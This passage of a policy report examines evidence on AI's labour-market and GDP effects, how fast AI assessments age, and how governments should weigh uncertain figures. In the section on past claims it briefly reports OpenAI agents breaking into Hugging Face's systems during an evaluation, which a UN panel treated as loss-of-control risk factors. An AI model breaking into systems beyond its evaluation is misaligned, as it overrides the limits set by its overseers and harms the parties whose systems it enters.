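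*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Because this figure compares two groups, it doesn't show how many jobs were lost. About the same gap would result if employment fell by 10% in the exposed jobs and rose by 11% in the comparison group, or if it stayed level in the exposed jobs and grew by 23% in the comparison group.

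Workers moving between the groups can also widen the gap. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and five move from the exposed group to the other. Nobody has become unemployed, but the groups now have 95 and 105 workers, a gap of almost 10%. The American result is good evidence that young people's careers have shifted away from exposed jobs, but weaker evidence that fewer of them are working.

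*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. These findings are compatible, because a year's hiring is small compared with the existing workforce. If an occupation has 1,000 workers and firms normally hire 100 a year to replace those who leave, a 20% cut in hiring shrinks it by only 2% in the first year. Studies of hiring will therefore usually detect a change before studies of employment do.

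Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a common cause such as a weak economy. If hiring had fallen by 15% in exposed jobs and 12% in the rest, a simple comparison would attribute at most three percentage points to AI. Even that could overstate AI's effect, because interest rates were rising sharply when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, were cutting back after a hiring boom.

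In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time.

Linked records make this stronger evidence about chatbot users than a study that infers AI use from job titles. But comparing users with non-users can miss a change that affects a whole occupation. If employers stop recruiting junior programmers, existing programmers may keep their jobs and pay whether or not they use chatbots. A survey of people in work also leaves out graduates who never got a job. The surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, before agents could complete long tasks, so they can't show the effects of current systems.

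National institutions could matter too. Collective agreements cover most Danish workers, which may slow changes in pay. They explain stable employment less convincingly, because Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily.

Together, the studies suggest that AI may have reduced openings for young people in some exposed jobs without causing widespread job losses. Carollo and colleagues likewise describe the effects on the American labour market as small and somewhat mixed. A government could reasonably respond by monitoring entry-level hiring more closely, but the evidence does not show how many young people are out of work because of AI.

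### What AI adds to the American economy

So far, building AI has had a clearer effect on economic statistics than using it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimated how much smaller the American economy would be without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that 75% of this went on imports, which do not add to American GDP, leaving about 0.3% of GDP spent on domestic production.

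Furman then ran the change through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which allows for higher interest rates and other reactions. In the model, GDP was about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom. The accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the total to 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both booms ended, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

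The result depends heavily on imports. With an import share of 85%, which Furman's reading of the trade data does not rule out, domestic spending would be 0.2% of GDP instead of 0.3%. But the model may also understate the effect. Furman warns in *What If?* that it tends to produce small effects, partly because its estimates come from calmer times.

Furman's calculation of the 0.6% left out any gains from workers using AI to produce more, and he described the signs of such gains as "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find small effects so far, and think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. A finance minister who saw faster growth in 2026 therefore could not infer that AI had made workers more productive.

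### Why productivity gains may arrive late

Large savings on individual tasks can become very small in national figures. The rough calculation is:

national gain = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent on suitable tasks × share of that time saved

If 40% of workers use AI for tasks that fill 10% of their hours, and it saves 30% of that time, the national productivity gain is 1.2%. Spread over three years, that is 0.4% a year, which ordinary swings could easily hide. Even this gain appears only if people use the saved time to produce more.

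Productivity may even fall at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) called this pattern the productivity J-curve because a graph of it dips before it rises. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, uses the J-curve to explain why measured productivity could be weak while the technology improves.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make 100 units a year. It assigns five of them to reorganise the business around AI, and output falls from 10,000 units to 9,500. The company still has 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The next year all 100 return to production and each makes 10% more, which raises output to 11,000. National accounts record a new server as investment, but they mostly treat time spent on retraining and redesigning work as an ordinary cost, so the first year's statistics include the lost output but not the value of the reorganisation.

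The companies that Anthropic interviewed said their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces, which fits the first half of the curve. Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the second half has begun. He saw the United States entering a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025, according to a February report (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Carollo and colleagues attribute the same rise mostly to causes older than generative AI. If they are right, the gains from AI are still to come, and may not come at all.

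The J-curve is a poor guide to the present because it fits almost any national productivity figure. Weak productivity could mean that firms are still reorganising or that AI isn't helping much, and strong productivity could have other causes. Comparing firms would test the theory better. If it is right, productivity should dip and recover first at the firms that reorganised earliest, and similar firms that made no changes shouldn't show this pattern.

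### Getting usage data to statistics offices

Statistics offices are well placed to run that test because they already hold confidential records of each firm's staff, pay and sales. If AI providers supplied the dates and amounts of each business customer's use, an office could match them to those records and follow the same firms for years. It could then separate light users from heavy ones without relying on managers' memories. Such matching would be one way to follow the UN panel's recommendation to update national statistical systems.

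Some outside researchers have gained access to usage data by agreement. In August, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a pilot in which Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of Claude use. Each group received statistics on about 250,000 conversations. Stanford's researchers found that more than half of the conversations they studied involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. METR is comparing how long programming tasks took with different Claude models, and its early results suggest that newer models save more time.

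The agreements let the researchers publish findings that embarrass Anthropic. The company could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. In each study, it removed or edited groups covering 3% to 4.3% of conversations, mostly groups that described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. These changes matter little when studying ordinary work, but they would seriously limit a study of misuse.

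The pilot would be hard to turn into official statistics. Anthropic chose the partners, and repeated privacy reviews made the work slow and expensive. The data also left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the pilot cannot show how AI use affects the businesses that rely on it most heavily. Each study drew a separate random sample, which protected privacy but prevented researchers from following the same users over time.

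Laws have produced less detailed data. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models focus on safety, and neither requires developers to report usage regularly to statistics offices. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users every six months. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to September 2025. That figure covers only one feature and counts occasional and daily users the same. To study productivity, a statistics office would need to know how much each business customer uses these services, which providers already record for billing.

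## Keeping an assessment up to date

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was out of date before it was published. The writing ended on December 5, 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. One of the results was on a reasoning test that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note to the report asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since it was written.

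### Where the months go

A test result gets older at every step before an official relies on it. Researchers test a model and write a paper. An assessment team finds the paper, drafts its text and at some point stops adding new material. Reviewers comment, the organisation publishes the assessment, and officials use it until the next edition appears.

Publishing test results in a paper can take months. Akhtar and colleagues, for example, studied benchmark saturation using developers' reports through November 2025. The newest data in their paper were about seven months old when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited it in July 2026.

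An assessment can go through final review and be published within about two months of its newest evidence. The second Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), used evidence published before December 2025 and came out on February 3, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UN panel's benchmark scores ran to April or May 2026, and its co-chairs presented the report on July 1, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The first Safety Report took no longer than these two.

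The evidence in an assessment ages most between its publication and the next edition. By the time the second Safety Report replaced the first, the first report's evidence was 14 months old. Review and publication accounted for at most two of those months. Halving that time would have saved at most one month, while publishing every six months would have saved about six.

A single evidence date can also make a report seem more current than much of its content. The UN panel's finding that about a third of teachers use AI dates from 2024, and its Danish evidence on pay and hours comes from surveys in 2023 and 2024. The panel handled one old result well: after reporting that AI agents beat human researchers on engineering tasks of up to two hours, it warned that models had improved since, so the result was "a floor, not a ceiling". A date beside every claim would let readers make such adjustments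 themselves.

### Shorter updates between full editions

The full editions of the Safety Report have followed the schedule of international AI summits. A UK government notice about the project, *International AI Safety Report*, dates the interim version to May 2024, when governments met in Seoul, and the first full report to January 2025, just before the Paris summit. The second full report came out before India's summit in February 2026. A summit gives ministers a reason to read the report, but AI companies do not schedule their releases around summits.

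In 2025 the project began publishing short Key Updates between full editions. The first is dated October 15 (Australian government, *First key update*, 2025) and the second November 25 (Australian government, *Second key update*, 2025). In the foreword to the first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes sometimes coming within weeks.

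The October update covered capabilities and used test scores from August, so just before the second full report came out, readers of the update had scores that were about five months old instead of 14 months old. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *Second Key Update* (2025), published in November, dealt with safeguards and risk management, so it did little to refresh the capability figures.

The UN panel's schedule also follows a meeting, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its annual report. The Dialogue met in July 2026 and meets again in 2027. Between reports, the panel can issue thematic briefs and, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel wrote that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". However, the subjects it suggested in July included the environment, child safety,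 governance instruments and uses of AI in particular sectors. Briefs on these subjects would add material but might not update the figures on what AI can do.

### The arithmetic of ageing

The formula for projecting a steadily doubling quantity forward also gives the error in an old figure:

true value today ÷ reported value = 2^(age ÷ doubling time)

An official who can accept an error of up to a factor f can set the right-hand side equal to f and solve for the age:

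greatest usable age = doubling time × log₂ f

At METR's latest and earliest doubling times for the time horizon, 3.6 and seven months, an old figure is too low by these factors:

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.3 |
| 14 months | 15 | 4 |

At the faster rate, an official who can accept an error of a factor of two can use a time horizon for 3.6 months, the time it takes to double. If the official can accept only a factor of 1.5, the limit is 2.1 months. Both limits count from the evidence date, so if a report takes two months to come out, readers can use it for about seven weeks before the error passes a factor of two. After a year, a figure from an annual report is useful only for decisions where a tenfold error is acceptable.

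The October Key Update cut the age of the evidence from 14 months to five. At a 3.6-month doubling time, that reduces the error from a factor of 15 to a factor of less than three.

As an assessment ages, it increasingly understates what AI can do, so some old figures are more useful than the table suggests. If AI could complete hour-long programming tasks two years ago, the best systems can presumably still do so. A ministry can therefore keep relying on an old finding that AI can do something, but not on one that it can't.

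The same formula applies to quantities that fall. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold per year, which means it halves about every 3.2 months, so an old budget soon overstates the cost of the same work.

### Projecting an old figure forward

An analyst can try to correct an old figure by multiplying it by the growth expected since. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, put the longest time horizon at about 40 minutes in January 2025. Projecting it 14 months ahead, to March 2026, gives very different answers depending on the rate:

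| Assumed doubling time | Growth over 14 months | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 | 40 minutes |
| 7 months | 4 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 3.6 months | 15 | about 10 hours |

METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published that March, was 12 hours. Projecting at the slower rate would have been more accurate than using the old figure unchanged, but still too low by a factor of 4.5. Projecting at the faster rate comes close, but an analyst in early 2025 had only the slower, seven-month estimate. METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements, so the faster rate may fit partly by luck.

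Reports can make projection easier by giving two dated values instead of one. In the October Key Update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the time horizon had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. That implies a doubling time of 4.4 months or less. A reader could have worked out that METR's seven-month estimate was too long without waiting for METR to revise it.

Extrapolating percentage scores takes more care because they can't exceed 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5% at the start of 2025 to 26% in August. The same proportional growth over the following eight months would have produced a score of 135%, but the best score in spring 2026 was 45%.

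### How past claims have aged

The table below compares claims from the Safety Report series, the UN panel and Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) with later evidence.

| Claim | Source | Evidence date | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress may continue or accelerate | Bengio, January 2025 | December 2024 | Epoch AI found in 2026 that progress had sped up |
| Best models score 26% on Humanity's Last Exam | Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | August 2025 | 45% in spring 2026 |
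| Best models solve over 60% of SWE-bench Verified | Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | Mid-2025 | OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value |
| The 50% time horizon is over two hours | Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | August 2025 | Up to 27 hours in November 2026 |
| Overall figures for jobs and wages have changed little | Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | Mid-2025 | Effects on the US labour market still small and mixed in 2026 |
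| Open-weight models lag by less than a year | Bengio and colleagues, November 2025 | Autumn 2025 | About four to eight months in 2026 |
| Agents reliably complete some half-hour coding tasks | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | November 2025 | 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for a model METR tested in February 2026 |
| At least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | November 2025 | Over a billion in July 2026 |
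| There were 362 reported AI incidents in 2025 | Stanford HAI, 2026 | End of 2025 | Only late reports can change it |
| Best models score 88% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | Spring 2026 | 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026 |
| The time horizon doubles every four to seven months | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | Spring 2026 | Every 3.6 months in November 2026 |
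| Young US workers in exposed jobs saw a 15% relative fall in employment | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | 2025 | A 19% gap in August 2026 |

The table shows large differences between kinds of claim, but it can't show what share of all claims in such reports go out of date, because it includes only prominent claims for which later evidence exists.

Statements about how much AI could do at a given time became the most outdated. The time horizon grew roughly twelvefold in 15 months, although METR changed its tasks in between. If "reliably" means an 80% success rate, the half-hour figure for coding was already too low by more than a factor of two in the month the second Safety Report came out. SWE-bench Verified went out of date as a measure, so a newer score on it would not have helped.

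Claims about the direction of change held up better. So did claims about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because both kinds improve and the gap changes more slowly than the capabilities of either. The figure of "at least 700 million" users also remained correct, since the wording allowed for growth. Counts for a completed year hardly go out of date.

Some claims stay accurate only because they rule out so little. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That may be the honest answer, but it could have appeared in any edition of their report and doesn't help a planner choose between courses of action.

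Claims that AI cannot yet do something are the most dangerous to leave uncorrected. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, the best AI score on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, while people scored 72.35%. If the two AI scores were a year apart, AI was gaining about five points a month and, at that rate, would have matched people about five weeks later. A minister who remembered only that people were still better could have been wrong by the time the index came out.

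The second Safety Report described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The UN panel found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system at once. People stopped the incident, so it does not strictly contradict the earlier statement, but an official who had taken that statement as reassurance for the year would have been badly prepared.

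### Fast reports and slow ones

The UN's climate panel inspired the Safety Report, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. In the Council on Foreign Relations article on the UN's AI panel, Oweke says the climate panel's assessment cycle lasts six to seven years and its biodiversity counterpart's lasts three. Governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries.

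A six-year cycle works for the climate because the main quantities change slowly. The carbon dioxide concentration in the air rises by roughly half a percent a year, so a six-year-old measurement is about 3% too low. If a time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for six years, it would double 20 times, and the six-year-old figure would be too low by a factor of about a million.

AI assessments already come in several faster forms:

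| Form | Speed | Review | Legitimacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-style assessment | Six to seven years | Several rounds, with government approval of summaries | Very high, because governments take part throughout | Very high |
| Annual report | About two months from newest evidence to publication, then a year in use | Outside experts, government nominees, companies and civil groups | High | High: over 100 experts for the second Safety Report |
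| Short update | Weeks or months after the last edition | Same advisory panel, narrower subject | Rests largely on the main report | Moderate: 18 writers for the October Key Update |
| Live tracker | Days or weeks after a model's release, though gaps occur | Mostly the group's own staff | Depends on the group's technical reputation | Continuous staffing and testing |
| Event-triggered notice | Weeks or months after an event | Less than for an annual report | Depends on who issues it | Low per notice, but hard to plan for |

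Slow reports have advantages. Subject experts reviewed early drafts of the second Safety Report, and a consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, senior researchers, civil society groups and 18 companies. Governments that have nominated advisers and commented on a draft may find it harder to dismiss the findings later. A small ministry can also brief its staff on one yearly report more easily than it can follow several trackers, each with its own methods and revisions.

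Broad participation is hard to maintain, however. The first edition's advisory panel included an official from the US Commerce Department. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is not listed among the countries and organisations that nominated members for the second edition. Government approval can also become an obstacle. Oweke notes that the climate panel's procedures have become harder as its subject has become more political. The UN's AI panel avoids that problem because the UN does not review or approve its findings.

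Whether extra review is worth the delay depends on the kind of error it would catch. Reviewers might have caught the software mistake that led METR to put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours instead of 12. But at a 3.6-month doubling time, an error of that size equals only one month of growth. A two-month review would have left the estimate two months out of date, which is a larger error than the one it prevented.

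Review is more valuable for errors that newer data would not reduce. Faster publication does not fix a faulty benchmark or a study that confuses the effects of AI with those of interest rates. Consensus reports are therefore better suited to definitions, judgements about methods and disputed explanations. The latest scores belong in a tracker, provided its owners keep old versions so that readers can see what has changed.

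A single author can be even quicker. Benaich (2026) describes revising *The State of AI Report 2026* "right up to the last minute" before its publication in October. Benaich also grades the previous year's predictions, a practice official bodies could usefully copy. But Benaich invests in AI companies, and the report is based on one person's selection of the evidence, not a conclusion that experts from many countries have accepted.

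The UN panel's first thematic brief shows the strengths and weaknesses of notices that respond to an event. The panel released it on September 21, 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in and in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. An annual report alone would have left governments waiting until 2027. To publish in time, the panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version". Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on the panel's links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A panel writing quickly about one of those companies needs to have dealt with such links in advance, although a longer review would not have removed them.

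Officials who read only notices of this kind also get a distorted view. A dramatic break-in prompts a notice, but AI may get steadily better at office work without any single event that would prompt one. A long gap between notices could mean that nothing important has happened or that nobody has had time to write one.

### Delays in adoption statistics

Statistics on AI adoption can also be old by the time officials use them. In December 2026, Eurostat's latest EU-wide figure for business use was still from 2025. But the number of users grows more slowly than the time horizon, so the same delay does less damage:

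| Quantity | Growth over one year | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Tenfold, at the latest rate | 3.6 months |
| ChatGPT messages, to June 2025 | Almost sixfold | 4.6 months |
| British firms using AI, to early 2026 | From 16% to 32% | 12 months |
| Finnish firms using AI, to 2026 | From 38% to 55% | 23 months |
| German firms using AI, to 2026 | From 26% to 37% | 24 months |

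If adoption across the EU grew as fast as in Germany, the 2025 figure of 20% would have risen to about 28%, or 1.4 times as high. The choice of survey can matter much more, since the highest estimate from the three American surveys in late 2025 was more than four times the lowest. A statistics office would usually improve its adoption figures more by settling its definitions than by publishing a few months earlier.

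The doubling formula will also fit adoption less well as more firms adopt AI, because the share of firms using it cannot pass 100%. Percentage points are then a better guide. A rise of 17 points in Finland is only a factor of 1.4, but it means about one firm in six began using AI within a year. A ministry planning training or support for businesses could find that many had already started using AI.

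The number of ChatGPT messages grew nearly as fast as the time horizon, so a year-old count would have been too low by a factor of almost six. Officials who plan for electricity demand or computing power need recent usage records, even if a yearly survey is good enough for counting firms.

Research on the effects of AI lags behind the systems in use, and no formula can correct for the delay. An analyst can update an old time horizon by multiplying it by its expected growth, but an effect of zero, like the one in the Danish study of chatbots, stays zero when multiplied. Finding out whether newer systems have changed pay or hours requires new data on the people who use them.

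## Combining the evidence and judging whether it suffices for a decision

Officials have to reach a judgement from figures on what AI can do, who uses it and what it changes. These figures often disagree, including on how much AI progress has sped up. On Anthropic's index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while the figure for all developers was 1.4.

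OpenAI's data show a much larger change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a fall is an improvement.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that compared models more directly. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight working hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares two models on one task, so it is not an estimate of how much progress has sped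 up.

### Index, dashboard or expert judgement

Averaging such figures into a single index isn't really meaningful, because a fall in log-perplexity and a rise in test scores have no common unit. The result also depends on the type of average used. For 1.9, 1.4 and 7.1, the arithmetic mean is 3.5, the geometric mean is 2.7 and the median is 1.9. A reader who sees only the index can't tell that the choice of average changes it by almost a factor of two.

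An index can also hide opposite movements. If a country scores 60 for AI capability and 40 for adoption, the average is 50. If capability then rises to 75 and adoption falls to 25, the average stays at 50, but the country has a very different problem. Indexes work best for comparing similar things, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does when it ranks models.

A dashboard avoids this by showing each indicator separately. But it can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because readers may not realise that several indicators share a source. For example, a dashboard that showed both the UN panel's and Microsoft's figures for AI use would show the same data twice. Dashboards also tend to omit whatever nobody measures. A minister would learn more from a row left visibly blank for the computing power that companies use for automated research than from a dashboard without that row.

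Structured expert judgement can take account of evidence that can't be plotted on a chart. In the Delphi method, a common version, experts privately give an estimate, a range and their reasons. An organiser circulates the answers without names, the experts revise their estimates, and the organiser reports the median. But the median can hide disagreement. If five experts say progress has sped up by a factor of 1.2 and five say a factor of 3, the median is 2.1, which none of them believes. Outsiders also find it hard to check how experts weighed the evidence, especially when some of it is secret.

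For most governments, the best way to combine the evidence is a dashboard that shows how confident experts are in each figure. The experts should publish the spread of their views as well as the median, and say which indicators draw on the same data.

### How to state confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales, which it set out in guidance to its authors in 2010. The authors first judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They combine these into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. When they can also put a probability on a finding, they describe it with a standard term. American intelligence analysts have a similar list in Intelligence Community Directive 203, but the same words can mean different things:

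| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

A 60% chance is "likely" in an American intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in a climate report. An AI assessment should therefore print the percentage next to the verbal term.

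Probability and confidence are separate. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An official who knows nothing about a company's unreleased model might also put the chance that it is dangerous at 50%, but with very low confidence, and one good test could completely change that estimate. The intelligence directive tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

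Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Under the directive, METR would have stated the likelihood in one sentence and explained its confidence in another, citing its limited access to the model and to information from Anthropic. METR did date its observations to September 23, almost seven weeks before publication, so readers can allow for their age.

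The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate facts from assumptions, consider other explanations and explain any change from earlier judgements. The last requirement would be particularly useful for AI, because if the estimate of capability doubles from one assessment to the next, ministers need to know whether the models improved or the test changed.

### How well experts have done

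In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours.

In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra explains that by early March the forecast seemed much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once in six attempts. Cotra attributed the low forecast to a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. Extrapolating from the pace in 2025 alone would have given 54 hours by December. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, if METR could still measure horizons that long.

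The November figure of 27 hours was much closer to the original forecast. Even if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 35 hours by the end of December, which is still within the original range. But models had become too capable for METR's old tasks to measure well, and the November figure came from new, harder ones. The horizon on the old kind of task might be well above 27 hours, so the figure isn't a reliable test of either forecast. A government that commissions forecasts should specify how they will be judged if the test changes.

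Experts have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought it plausible that models would reach eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached just over two hours. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

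Forecasts from larger groups give a better test than individual forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, about four AI results that it could check by mid-2025. Three were benchmark scores, and the fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave the results that occurred a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters gave them about 10%. For the gold medal, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

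The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

Each score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On the gold medal question, the experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Four results from one fast-moving field are too few to show that experts are always too cautious, but they do show that averaging many people's views doesn't remove an error that most of them share.

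The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts. In its first published results, in late 2025, only 23% of panellists expected AI to saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier. Because the surveys are repeated, officials can learn which panellists forecast well and how far off the group tends to be. Until the panel has a longer record, officials should treat its median forecast as one more indicator and assume that the range of possible outcomes is wider than the experts estimate.

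### A one-page assessment for early December 2026

The table below applies these methods to the evidence available in the first week of December. The confidence levels follow the climate panel's approach of judging the evidence and how well sources agree. The entries on adoption and economic effects cover the United States, which has some of the best data. Another government would use its own data.

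| Subject | Value | Range | Evidence date | Main error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best public models | 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on checkable tasks | About 14 to 54 hours | November 2026 | Most human times are estimates | Medium |
| Unreleased models | About two months ahead of public models at Anthropic | Three weeks or more, with no known upper limit | September 2026 | Covers one company | Low |
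| Rate of progress | Time horizon doubles every 3.6 months | About 3 to 5 months | November 2026 | Covers little work that needs judgement | Medium |
| Adoption | 43% of workers use generative AI for their jobs | 12% (daily) to 43% (at all) | November 2025 to early 2026 | Depends on what counts as use | High |
| Effect of building AI | GDP about 0.3% higher | 0.2% to 0.6% | Third quarter of 2026 | Uncertain share of imports and effect of share prices | Medium |
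| Effect of using AI | Small productivity gain, with no agreed figure | Almost nothing to much of the recent rise in productivity growth | Third quarter of 2026 | Hard to separate AI from other causes | Low |

The range for public models assumes a factor-of-two error in either direction, which is typical of METR's published intervals. METR also found that its results depended more on analysis choices as models outgrew its old tasks. The claim that the best models can do some day-long software tasks is more certain than the 27-hour figure.

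The figure for unreleased models may already be wrong. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, which tends to widen the gap between unreleased and released models. The company has also delayed the full internal use of one model, which tends to narrow it. An official could resolve this by asking Anthropic, but another public benchmark would not resolve it.

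### Four decisions

How certain a government needs to be depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss, p, satisfies:

p > C ÷ L

Extra evidence helps only if it could move p across that line.

**Responding to a sudden cyber capability.** The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into its hardest simulated network in every run. Suppose a government could spend £10 million checking its critical systems and so prevent an attack that would cost £500 million. The checks are worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 2%, or above 4% if they would prevent only half the loss. The test does not show how often a real attack would succeed, but the government has enough evidence to justify the checks now without knowing that. It would need much more evidence before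 cutting hospitals off from the internet, which would do serious harm even if no attack came.

A law might impose extra duties once a model's 50% time horizon passes 40 hours, a working week. The best estimate for the most capable public model is 27 hours. If the true value has a 95% chance of lying within a factor of two of that estimate, there is a 13% chance that the model has already passed the threshold. A company and a regulator could therefore both cite METR's work and reach opposite conclusions about whether the duties apply.

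The law could settle this by specifying which end of the range triggers the duties. If the duties begin when the top of the range reaches 40 hours, they apply once the central estimate is 20 hours, which it already is. If they begin only when the bottom reaches 40 hours, the central estimate must reach 80. At the current pace, the two versions would take effect about seven months apart. The evidence is good enough for a cautious threshold with a fixed method of measurement, but not for one that depends on a few hours' difference.

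**Labour-market policy.** Suppose a national retraining scheme costs 1 billion dollars, and saves 1.5 billion if AI is the reason young people can't find work but nothing if the cause is a weak economy. The scheme is worth funding only if the government is at least 67% sure that AI is the cause. The American, French and Canadian studies don't support that much certainty, and none of them shows how many young people would benefit. They do justify spending a much smaller amount to link AI usage records to employment data and to try out retraining in a few exposed occupations. But people who miss a first job while the government waits may earn less for years. The government could shorten the delay by designing the full scheme now and deciding in advance what result would justify launching it.

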